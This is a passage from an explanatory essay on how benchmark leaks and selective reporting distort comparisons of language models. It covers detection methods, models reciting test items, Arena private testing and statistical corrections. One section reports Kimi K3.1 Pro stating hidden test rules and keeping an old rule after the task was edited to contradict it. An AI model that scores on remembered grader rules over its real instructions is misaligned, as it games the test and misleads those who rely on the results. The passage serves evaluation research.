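When the training data are secret, outsiders can search public web text instead, as the monitor built on infini-gram mini does. This shows which test items a developer could easily have collected, but not which ones it trained on. For example, the monitor found almost none of HumanEval, yet ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce nearly all of it from memory.

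### Testing whether the items look familiar

A likelihood test uses the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a test item $x$ with $T$ tokens, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Training on an item raises the probability a model assigns to its text. But a model can also easily predict a short, plainly worded question it has never seen, so testers have tried to correct for how predictable a text is. The Min-K% method averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unseen text usually contains a few surprising words. The Zlib method compares the model's result with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the same text.

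Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tried these tests on 13 models whose training data are public. They measured how well each test separated datasets that a model had trained on from datasets published later, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen seen dataset gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The plain likelihood test reached 75.7%, Min-K% 78.5% and Zlib 89.6%. On OLMo-7B, the three scored only 65.6%, 72.7% and 78.1%, so the plain likelihood test would rank about a third of such pairs the wrong way round.

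#### The order of the items

In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on how predictable the questions are. A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order too. The tester therefore compares the probability the model assigns to the items in their published order with the probability it assigns to the same items shuffled. A clean model has no reason to prefer the published order, provided that nobody sorted the items by topic or difficulty. With $m$ random shuffles, of which $k$ are at least as probable as the published order,

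$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+m}$$

If the model gives all 999 shuffles of a dataset a lower probability than the published order, p is 0.001. The order test is unusual among detection methods because the tester knows how often it would wrongly flag a model that hadn't seen the dataset.

ERNIE learned the order of one test so well that, after answering an OpenBookQA question, it wrote out the next 15 items in the order of the test set and got 14 of them exactly right. But the order test detects little if the developer shuffled the items before training or collected them from scattered web pages. Zawalski and colleagues place the order test among methods that often miss leaks or rest on narrow assumptions.

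#### CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) measures how examples in the prompt affect a model's predictions. An example from a dataset the model wasn't trained on usually helps it predict another item, because the example shows the format and style. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt the recall of memorised text.

The tester first records $L(x)$ for each item on its own, then puts one or more randomly chosen items from the same dataset in front of it and records the new value, $L(x \mid \text{context})$. The CoDeC score is the share of the $N$ items for which the context made things worse:

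$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[L(x_i \mid \text{context}) < L(x_i)\big]$$

CoDeC separated datasets the models had seen in training from unseen ones with an impressive AUC of 99.9%, but this was an easier task than the one a reader of benchmark tables faces. The seen datasets were parts of the models' training corpora, such as a large collection of scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites. It's harder to tell whether a corpus of trillions of tokens contains 500 test items.

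Zawalski and colleagues partly answer this worry by testing the same datasets before and after training models on them. They fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time. But such concentrated training leaves a much stronger trace than an accidental leak early in pre-training, so the experiment doesn't show that CoDeC would detect that kind of leak.

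CoDeC also can't distinguish test items from other items of the same kind. A model fine-tuned on MMLU had a high CoDeC score even on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. A developer who trained on GSM8K's official training split, which is allowed, could therefore look much like one who trained on the test split. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data, and see it as a sign that the model has specialised in that kind of text. The score is still useful to someone worried about inflated results, because training targeted at a benchmark can inflate them too.

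A single score is hard to interpret. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, especially if their items differ greatly. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, since an outlier can be suspicious at a lower score. They also tested more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks. Most scored well below 80%, though a few came close to it or stood out from the others.

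The largest models generally had very low scores, which Zawalski and colleagues attribute to better generalisation. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies in the experiments with planted items. A low score for a large model could mean that it never trained on the dataset, or that it predicts text so well that the context makes little difference.

CoDeC takes little enough compute to run on a long list of datasets. With 500 items in each, checking models A and B on all 47 would take 94,000 passes, two per item for each model. But outsiders usually can't run it on closed models, because it needs token probabilities for the test items themselves, and the companies that sell access to those models seldom provide them.

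### Letting a base model keep writing

Verbatim recitation is much stronger evidence of a leak than a high probability. Some earlier tests gave a model the first half of a test question and checked whether it could produce the second, but a model may be able to guess the ending from the beginning. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues ruled out such guesses by letting each base model keep writing after its answer and looking for other items from the same test, none of which had been in the prompt. They turned off the signals that normally end an answer, so the model continued until it reached a length limit.

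Under their matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one piece. The rule ignores differences in capitalization and spacing but allows no paraphrases, renamed variables or equivalent formulas. For HumanEval, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count.

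These are the percentages of test items that each model recited. The last column shows the result for ERNIE if the question alone has to match:

| Dataset | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | ERNIE, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 | 98.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
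| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 44.6 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 17.1 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 25.4 |
| MBPP+ | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 44.7 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 98.8 |
| AGIEval (English) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| BBH | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
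| DROP | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.7 |

On the other seven datasets, no model recited more than 0.4% of the items. They are TriviaQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and SuperGPQA.

The WinoGrande figures probably don't show a leak. The dataset consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must decide who gets the easier cases in one sentence (Maria) and the harder cases in the other (Sarah). A model that sees one sentence in its prompt can produce the other by swapping the word. All four models matched about the same share of examples, including the two that recited little from other datasets, and Qin and colleagues warn against treating these matches as leaks.

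HumanEval+ has the opposite problem, because it looks nearly clean if you see only that ERNIE recited 6.1% of it. It uses the same 164 tasks as HumanEval, of which ERNIE recited 96.3%, but checks the programs with more tests. The last column shows that ERNIE also wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions. The reference solutions in the two datasets can differ, and the strict rule requires an exact copy of the HumanEval+ version. The 6.1% is probably low because ERNIE recited the tasks with their original HumanEval solutions.

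The limit on output length also affects how many questions a model recites. MBPP+ consists of 378 questions drawn from MBPP. ERNIE recited 44.7% of the MBPP+ questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but only 25.4% of the MBPP questions with a limit of 256. The prompts weren't identical, so length may not be the only cause. MMLU also had a limit of 256 tokens, so its 6.9% could well be an underestimate.

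Baidu trained ERNIE on 33.5 trillion tokens. In the experiments with planted items, the effect of a few early copies faded with further training, so near-complete recitation of HumanEval suggests that its items appeared many times or late in training. Baidu recommends the model as "a clean research baseline" in its launch announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). By this it means a single checkpoint from before any later training, not training data free of test items. Researchers who build on the model may unknowingly inherit the leaked answers. As of early December 2026, English and Chinese news coverage had not included a reply from Baidu.

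### What the Anti-Hack score corrects

Qin and colleagues' Anti-Hack score, the correction that moved ERNIE from first place to last, counts every recited item as wrong. Three of the 20 datasets account for about three-quarters of the drop in ERNIE's score. It falls from 100 to 3.66 on HumanEval, from 98.6 to 14.2 on OpenBookQA, and from 91.21 to 17.21 on GSM8K.

The published figures also show how often ERNIE was right on the items that it did not recite, which helps to judge how harsh the correction is. For GSM8K, those are 19.9% of the test, and correct answers to them make up 17.21% of the test, so ERNIE solved about 86% of them. The same calculation for three datasets gives these percentages:

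| Dataset | Correct among recited items | Correct among the rest | Best of the other three models, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99 | 97 | 96 |
| GSM8K | 92 | 86 | 85 |
| GPQA-Main | 76 | 50 | 51 |

Recitation seems to have made little difference on OpenBookQA, where ERNIE also correctly answered nearly all the questions it had not recited. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was 26 points higher on the items it had recited than on the rest. Its overall GPQA score of 59.15 was 8 points ahead of the next model's, but that lead disappears on the items it had not recited. As the formula for leaked items implies, a leak raises a score most when the model would otherwise get many of the questions wrong.

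Scoring each model only on the items it didn't recite would leave ERNIE in first place, with an average of about 84 against 78 to 80 for the others. But this method is too generous, because it still counts leaked items that the model didn't recite. On HumanEval+, it would treat nearly the whole test as clean. The recited items may also differ in difficulty from the rest. ERNIE could therefore rank anywhere from first to last, depending on how one treats the leaked items.

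The Anti-Hack score also penalises the cleaner models for leaks that probably didn't happen, because it marks WinoGrande matches as wrong even though Qin and colleagues don't regard them as evidence of leakage. This lowers DeepSeek's and Hy3's averages by about half a point each, which is more than a third of their total loss. However, the strict rule lets ERNIE keep most of its HumanEval+ score. If only the question had to match, ERNIE's average would fall to 60.93 instead of 68.55, although the order of the four models would stay the same.

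### Hidden test rules in an agent's reasoning

The continuation test needs a base model that anyone can download. Most products use models with further training, which makes them stop after answering. Testers can still check the reasoning of some of these models for details that only the dataset's author should know.

In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents tasks to carry out on the command line and checks the results with tests the agents can't see. According to their report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, in 23.3% of its attempts the model stated rules found only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the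 old rule.

Qin and colleagues repeated the search in two ways. First, they let each model attempt each task once, as normal, and had another model check its reasoning for a hidden rule that appeared neither in the task nor in anything the first model had read while working on it. Second, they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, so that it would continue by listing the instructions it had supposedly received.

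| Tasks with a possible hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and it doesn't mention how high or low each voice may sing. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Another task is to calculate radioactivity in food. The model considered an extra correction that made physical sense, but left it out on the grounds that its instructions ruled it out. The instructions contained no such rule, and the resulting answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

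The model may have guessed some of these rules. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so a model trained on them might supply those ranges without having seen the test. The counts also come from an automatic judge, which can mistake a sensible assumption for a hidden rule. The older model's counts were low, so guessing probably explains only some of the cases, though a stronger model may guess better. The experiment with the edited file is the strongest evidence, because a model that was only guessing sensible requirements should have followed the new instruction.

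The hidden tests may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned the rules through reinforcement learning on the same tasks or close copies of them. Either would inflate its score. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives Moonshot's own result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 65.7%. If the model passed 9 of the 63 tasks only because it knew a hidden rule, recall would account for about 14 points of its score on those 63 tasks, not counting any rules it used without stating them. It could have passed some of those 9 anyway, and nobody has published a corrected score. English-language news coverage had not carried a response from Moonshot by early December.

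### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from bug reports in public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version to remove unfair ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

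In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned.
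- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If those tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model couldn't score much above 84%.

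Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from a leak. A model that has seen the original repair can use the function name that the test requires, while an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which adds 6.2 points to its score on the full benchmark. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly linked it to version 4.1 of Django, the web framework used in the task. It may have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

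To look for leaks more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 could see the task description, the original repair and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much new detail the answers contained. All three models being questioned reproduced either the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word and named the file and function it came from.

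An investigator that knows the answer may reveal part of it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model could recall. All three models had evidently seen some of the test, but without those shares a reader can't tell whether one gained more than the others, which would affect their ranking.

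When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but the same procedure found some leaks in SWE-bench Pro too. They were rarer and less severe than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. Because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also public, newer models have had more opportunity to train on them.

### Why a clean result doesn't clear a dataset

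Every method described here can miss a leak. A search for matching words misses paraphrases, and the order test misses shuffled items. Zawalski and colleagues cite research showing that most tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text fail for large language models, which are usually trained on each text only once. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of detection studies with similar findings.

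A leak can also raise a model's score before the model can recite the leaked items. In separate experiments with planted items, four copies were enough to improve multiple-choice answers, while small models needed around 100 to reproduce long solutions. ERNIE recited no complete item from MATH-500, but it wrote out 2% of the questions exactly, and no one can tell from this test whether it had seen the others.

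How much a clean result should reassure a reader depends on how many leaks the method catches. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of datasets leaked to a model, and that a test detects a leak with probability $d$ and wrongly flags a clean dataset with probability $f$. The chance that a dataset leaked even though the test found nothing is

$$P(\text{leaked} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

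In the comparison of A and B, about 44 of the 47 datasets would be public. Suppose half of those leaked to A, and a test catches 40% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of clean datasets. The test will flag about nine datasets and pass 35, of which about 13 will have leaked. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that a dataset leaked from 50% to only 38%.

Removing the nine flagged datasets doesn't settle the comparison either. If A won about the same proportion of them as of the full list, A loses six wins and B loses three, leaving a tally of 25 to 13. A still has 66% of the wins, but the sign test now gives a p-value of 0.07, and about a third of the remaining datasets are contaminated.

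Finding a leak doesn't show that it changed the score. Training on enough new text can erase the effect of an early leak, and a strong model may have answered correctly without it. An outsider can sometimes prove that a model was trained on a test, as with ERNIE and HumanEval, but can rarely work out how many points the leak added or show that a rival model had no similar leak.

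## How the choice of results and settings changes the winner

Even if no test items leaked and every reported number is accurate, a developer can put its model ahead by choosing which datasets to report, which version of its model to enter, which harness settings to use, which rivals to test, and how carefully to set them up. If it makes any of these choices after seeing the scores, the published results will tend to make its model look better than it is. A search for leaked items won't reveal this inflation from selection.

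*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways in which researchers can mislead others, or themselves, about how well a model performs. Ten of them, such as hiding the training data, make results hard for others to check. Most of the rest involve contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting. Cherry-picking includes "hacking", which is choosing a setting after seeing which one gives the best result, and "nerfing", which is weakening a rival, for instance by spending less time on its prompts. Leech and colleagues think five of the ten cherry-picking practices could plausibly happen by accident. They give examples of these practices but don't estimate how common they are.

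### Which datasets appear

Suppose B's developer has the same 47 results as A's developer. It could publish the 16 datasets on which B won, add five of A's wins so that the table looks balanced, and announce that B leads by 16 to 5. Both developers' tables would be accurate, but the sign test would give a p-value of 0.027 for B's lead, lower than the 0.040 behind A's claim.

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues found that the winner can change even when nobody is trying to favour a model. They averaged the scores of more than 55 models over every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. The 70 sets produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top-three rankings.

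Choosing which datasets to report can make even a useless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives the example of a method for comparing time series (measurements over time, such as hourly electricity use). The method deletes the first quarter of each series and compares the rest. Results on the whole archive show that this is a bad idea, but the method beat the standard one on each of twenty hand-picked datasets. A reader who saw only those twenty couldn't tell whether the researchers had chosen them before or after getting the results.

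Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, counted how many forecasting methods could benefit from a favorable choice of datasets. They ran 13 methods, from simple formulas to neural networks, on 13 datasets. They then ranked the methods by percentage error on different-sized subsets of the datasets and looked for the subsets that suited each method best.

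| Datasets in the table | Methods that could come first | Methods that could finish in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not given | 77% |

Papers in this field typically use four datasets. Choosing the right four could make any of six of the 13 methods look best. The neural networks Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset, yet Informer could come first in a table of five datasets and TCN in a table of six. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

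These percentages show how far a determined researcher could skew a comparison, not what researchers usually do. Roque and colleagues also define "cherry-picking" more broadly than most people would, counting even a small set of datasets picked at random. General-purpose language models may rank more consistently across datasets than forecasting methods do, so the figures may not apply to them.

Selective reporting can distort a comparison across 47 datasets less than one across four, but still by a lot. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A's developer tests both on 60 datasets and drops 13 that B won. If the results are independent, the remaining 47 will show a statistically significant lead for A 45% of the time. If the developer published all 60, the chance would be 1.4%.

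### Which version of the model

Developers usually end up with several candidate versions of a model, which differ in their training data or settings. Suppose that $k$ versions are equally good and that their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise with standard error $\sigma$. The probability that all $k$ scores are less than $x$ standard errors above the true score is $\Phi(x)^k$. The best score is therefore too high by an average of

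$$\sigma m_k, \qquad m_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. The table below gives this average in standard errors, then in points for a 500-item test on which the true score is 84%. The last two columns give it in rating points on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

| Versions tried | Standard errors | 500-item test | Arena, 1,000 votes each | Arena, 3,000 votes each |
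|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 16.9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.1 | 20.5 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.7 | 24.7 | 14.3 |

The first few attempts raise the best score the most. Picking the best of five equally good versions adds an average of 1.16 standard errors to the score, and trying another 45 adds only 1.09 more. On the dataset where A scored 86% and B scored 84%, A's true score could also be 84%, because the best of five versions with that true score would average 85.9%.

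The gain is smaller when the versions make similar errors. If the errors of every pair of versions have correlation $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

The developer gains more if it can choose a different version for each dataset. Suppose A and B are equally good on every dataset, but A's developer tests two versions of A on each one and reports the better score, while B gets one attempt. If the three scores are independent, each is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two-thirds of the time, or about 31 of the 47 datasets on average. The similarity between A's two versions would lower this figure, but the example shows that choosing between only two versions can produce a tally like the one in A's announcement.

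Meta apparently did something like this with Llama 4, released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Every number in a table made that way can be correct even though no single model achieved all of them.

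#### Private testing on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns users' choices between two anonymous answers into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. New prompts arrive every day, so a developer can't train on a fixed list of questions, but it can still test many versions of a model and release the one with the best rating.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happened by collecting 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. On the main leaderboard, they identified 10 private versions from Google, 7 from Amazon and, shortly before the release of Llama 4, 27 from Meta. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. According to the paper, Meta then publicly released one model, which ranked second.

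Singh and colleagues also experimented on the site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The uncertainty for the identical copies was about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who published only the higher rating would still have gained 17 points without improving the model.

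In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, versions of a model had an average rating of 1200, and testing 20 of them raised the best rating by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix. Arena replied that the gain depended entirely on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the versions would differ. According to Arena's own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and new votes after release gradually remove that gain.

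The two sides are partly measuring different things. If all the versions are equally good, the gain comes only from noise. In that case, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, using an approximation that runs a little high. The exact figure is 14.3, which is close to Arena's. If the versions differ in quality, the developer also gains by finding a better one. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. For 50 such versions, the exact gain over the average version is about 47 points. About 43 of these come from choosing a version that users prefer, and only 4 come from noise and would disappear with new votes.

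Arena therefore has a good case that most of a large gain would be real, and it argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a developer who submits only one version doesn't get that help. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a model family that was weaker on average beat a stronger one because its developer had tested several versions and the rival had submitted only one. The ranking may be correct for the two published models but mislead readers about which developer generally makes better ones.

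Private testing also gives a developer more of Arena's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score barely changed. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to Arena's own rankings. The experiment is still an example of training that improves performance on one kind of test and not on another.

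Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, which they disclose in the paper. Arena is defending its own product. It says any developer could test private versions under a policy it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no academic groups doing so and suspect that many didn't know they could.

#### What Arena has changed

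Arena promised in its reply to mark some ratings as provisional. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it adopted a rule for this on 18 September 2025. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, the model's rating is now tagged "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, new votes will only reduce the inflation, and an equal number of them would halve it.

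Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every version and limiting how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private versions, with no fixed limit, and Arena gives the results only to the developer. When Arena first responded to the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that the unpublished scores would help people judge how good a developer is at making useful models.

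Arena has been stricter about swapping one model for another. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters, not the version people could download. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the downloadable version to the site. Developers who want a public rating just before release must now confirm in writing that the model they test is the one they will release.

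### Which harness settings

A coding agent has to install software, run programs and fix its mistakes, so its score depends partly on the computer it works on. If the computer runs out of memory or the time limit is too short, the agent can fail a task it would otherwise have solved. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a February 2026 report from Anthropic, reports a difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. That is more than the gap between the top entries on the leaderboard. A developer could gain those points by giving its own agent more computing resources, perhaps without realising that this affects the score.

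The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they needed, then looked for reasonable limits that left the scores unchanged. Agents now run out of time or hit errors less often than in version 3.0. This makes results more comparable if developers use the recommended limits when they run the test themselves.

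Even with the same settings, an agent's score changes from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two agent programs. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of ten independent runs would be, on average, 2.3 points above the agent's mean score. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that these may be noise.

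The rule for turning an agent's behaviour into a score can also matter. On 12 October 2026, Arena changed how it measures an agent's use of the command line. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never made a mistake got no credit. The new one measures failures per command, using a language model to identify the failures. According to the Arena changelog, many models' scores shifted, although the models hadn't changed. The new rule seems better, but a developer who could choose between the two after seeing the results would pick the one that favoured its model.

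Differences in harness also affect simple question-and-answer tests. Leech and colleagues report that the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's original Llama model scored about 30% lower on MMLU with one widely used harness than with two others, because of tiny differences in prompt layout. That case is old and the effect unusually large, but inconsistent settings are still common in the results that developers publish. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' own scores on 148 benchmarks. To check whether their findings depended on inconsistent test procedures, they had to set aside 38 benchmarks with conflicting procedures.

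Giving every model the same harness isn't necessarily fair because, as Leech and colleagues point out, a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. But allowing a different prompt for each model creates another choice that a developer can exploit. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI reports a score for each combination of model and agent program rather than naming a single correct setup. Similarly, Arena lists a model separately if it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

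Each choice also multiplies the number of possible results. A developer with three versions of a model, three prompts and two agent programs has 18 possible results for one dataset, without running the same setup twice. If the setups were equally good and their errors independent, the best result would be 1.8 standard errors too high on average, or 3 points on the 500-item test.

### Which rivals, and how much effort they get

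Scoring B two points too low increases A's lead as much as scoring A two points too high. If B is poorly configured, $c_B$ is negative in the equation for the difference between two scores, and this adds to A's lead. Developers know their own models best and have good reason to configure them well, so they can configure a rival less well without meaning to mislead.

The simplest way to change the winner is to choose a weak competitor for the comparison. Leech and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude 3, it compared the model with GPT-4, although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was already available. They also cite a finding from physics that, of the papers claiming to solve differential equations faster with machine learning than with traditional methods, 79% had used a weak version of the traditional method. Another trick is to compare a finished assistant with a rival's base model.

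A comparison can also give a strong opponent fewer attempts at each question. When Google launched Gemini, it reported a GSM8K score based on the most common of 32 answers to each question, alongside a GPT-4 Turbo score based on a single worked answer. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the most common of five answers will be right at least 68% of the time.

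Such comparisons are even harder with current models because users can set how long a model reasons before answering. On 13 October 2026, Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its search leaderboard at the "max" setting and Claude Opus 5.5 at "medium". Arena includes the setting in each model's name, but if a developer's table left it out, the same two scores would look like a fair comparison.

Full disclosure would solve most of this, because a reader who knew every version, setting and run that a developer had tried could work out how much the selection had helped. Leech and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in practice, since the details of a modern model can fill hundreds of pages and few readers could understand them. This is a manageable problem for the repair view, because even a short statement of how many versions and settings the developer tried would let readers make a rough correction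 using the table of best-of-$k$ values.

### Innocent reasons for missing results

Most missing results are probably not losses that developers chose to hide. Lin and Lin's table covers 354 model configurations, and developers had reported only 10.3% of the possible scores, so a missing score is normal. Scores can be missing for at least three innocent reasons.

Roque and colleagues mention computing cost as one reason researchers use few datasets. An agent may need hours of computing for each task, and careful testing requires several runs, so cost is a better excuse for skipping an agent test than for skipping a short multiple-choice test.

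Developers also drop tests that have become too easy. Terminal-Bench's developers removed such tasks from version 4.0, and Dehghani and colleagues describe how researchers lose interest in a benchmark once models reach human level or stop improving. If A and B both score 97%, leaving out the result hides very little about which is better. Lin and Lin point out that the same test may still be useful for weaker models.

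Finally, B's developer can't have reported a score on a benchmark that came out after B did. A's developer could run B on it now, if B is still available, but would then be choosing the settings for a rival's model.

The pattern of missing results can help distinguish these explanations. If cost is the reason, the missing tests should mostly be expensive ones, and if saturation is the reason, they should be tests with scores near the maximum. It is more suspicious when a developer drops a cheap, difficult test that it reported for its previous model and that rivals still report. Even that isn't proof, because the developer may have found faults in the test. An innocent reason can also leave a biased table, since a developer who can afford only some of the tests may pick those on which it expects to do well.

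The effect on the 47 datasets depends on how the missing results would have turned out. If A's developer left out 13 of 60 datasets and B won all 13, the full tally is 31 to 29 and the sign test gives

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{60}} \sum_{k=31}^{60} \binom{60}{k} \approx 0.90$$

If A lost on all 13 datasets that the developer left out, the full tally would be 31 to 29. Two equally good models would be at least this far apart 90% of the time, so the results would give almost no evidence that A is better. If the developer left out the 13 for reasons unrelated to the results, A would probably have won about nine of them. The full tally would then be 40 to 20, with a p-value of 0.013, which is stronger evidence for A than the developer published. The table of 47 results looks the same in both cases. Even a single hidden loss would undermine the claim, because the tally would become 31 to 17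 and the p-value would rise to 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

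## What 31 wins out of 47 prove once chance is counted

Suppose that no test items leaked, that A's developer reported every dataset it tried, and that it set up both models equally well. A's lead must then come either from a real difference or from luck. The sign test gave a p-value of 0.040 for a tally of 31 to 16. How much that proves depends on the claim, because "A is better than B" can mean at least three things:

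- A is better on average across datasets like these.
- A is better on at least one of the 47 datasets.
- A is better on particular datasets, which the developer names.

### Average, at least one, or named datasets

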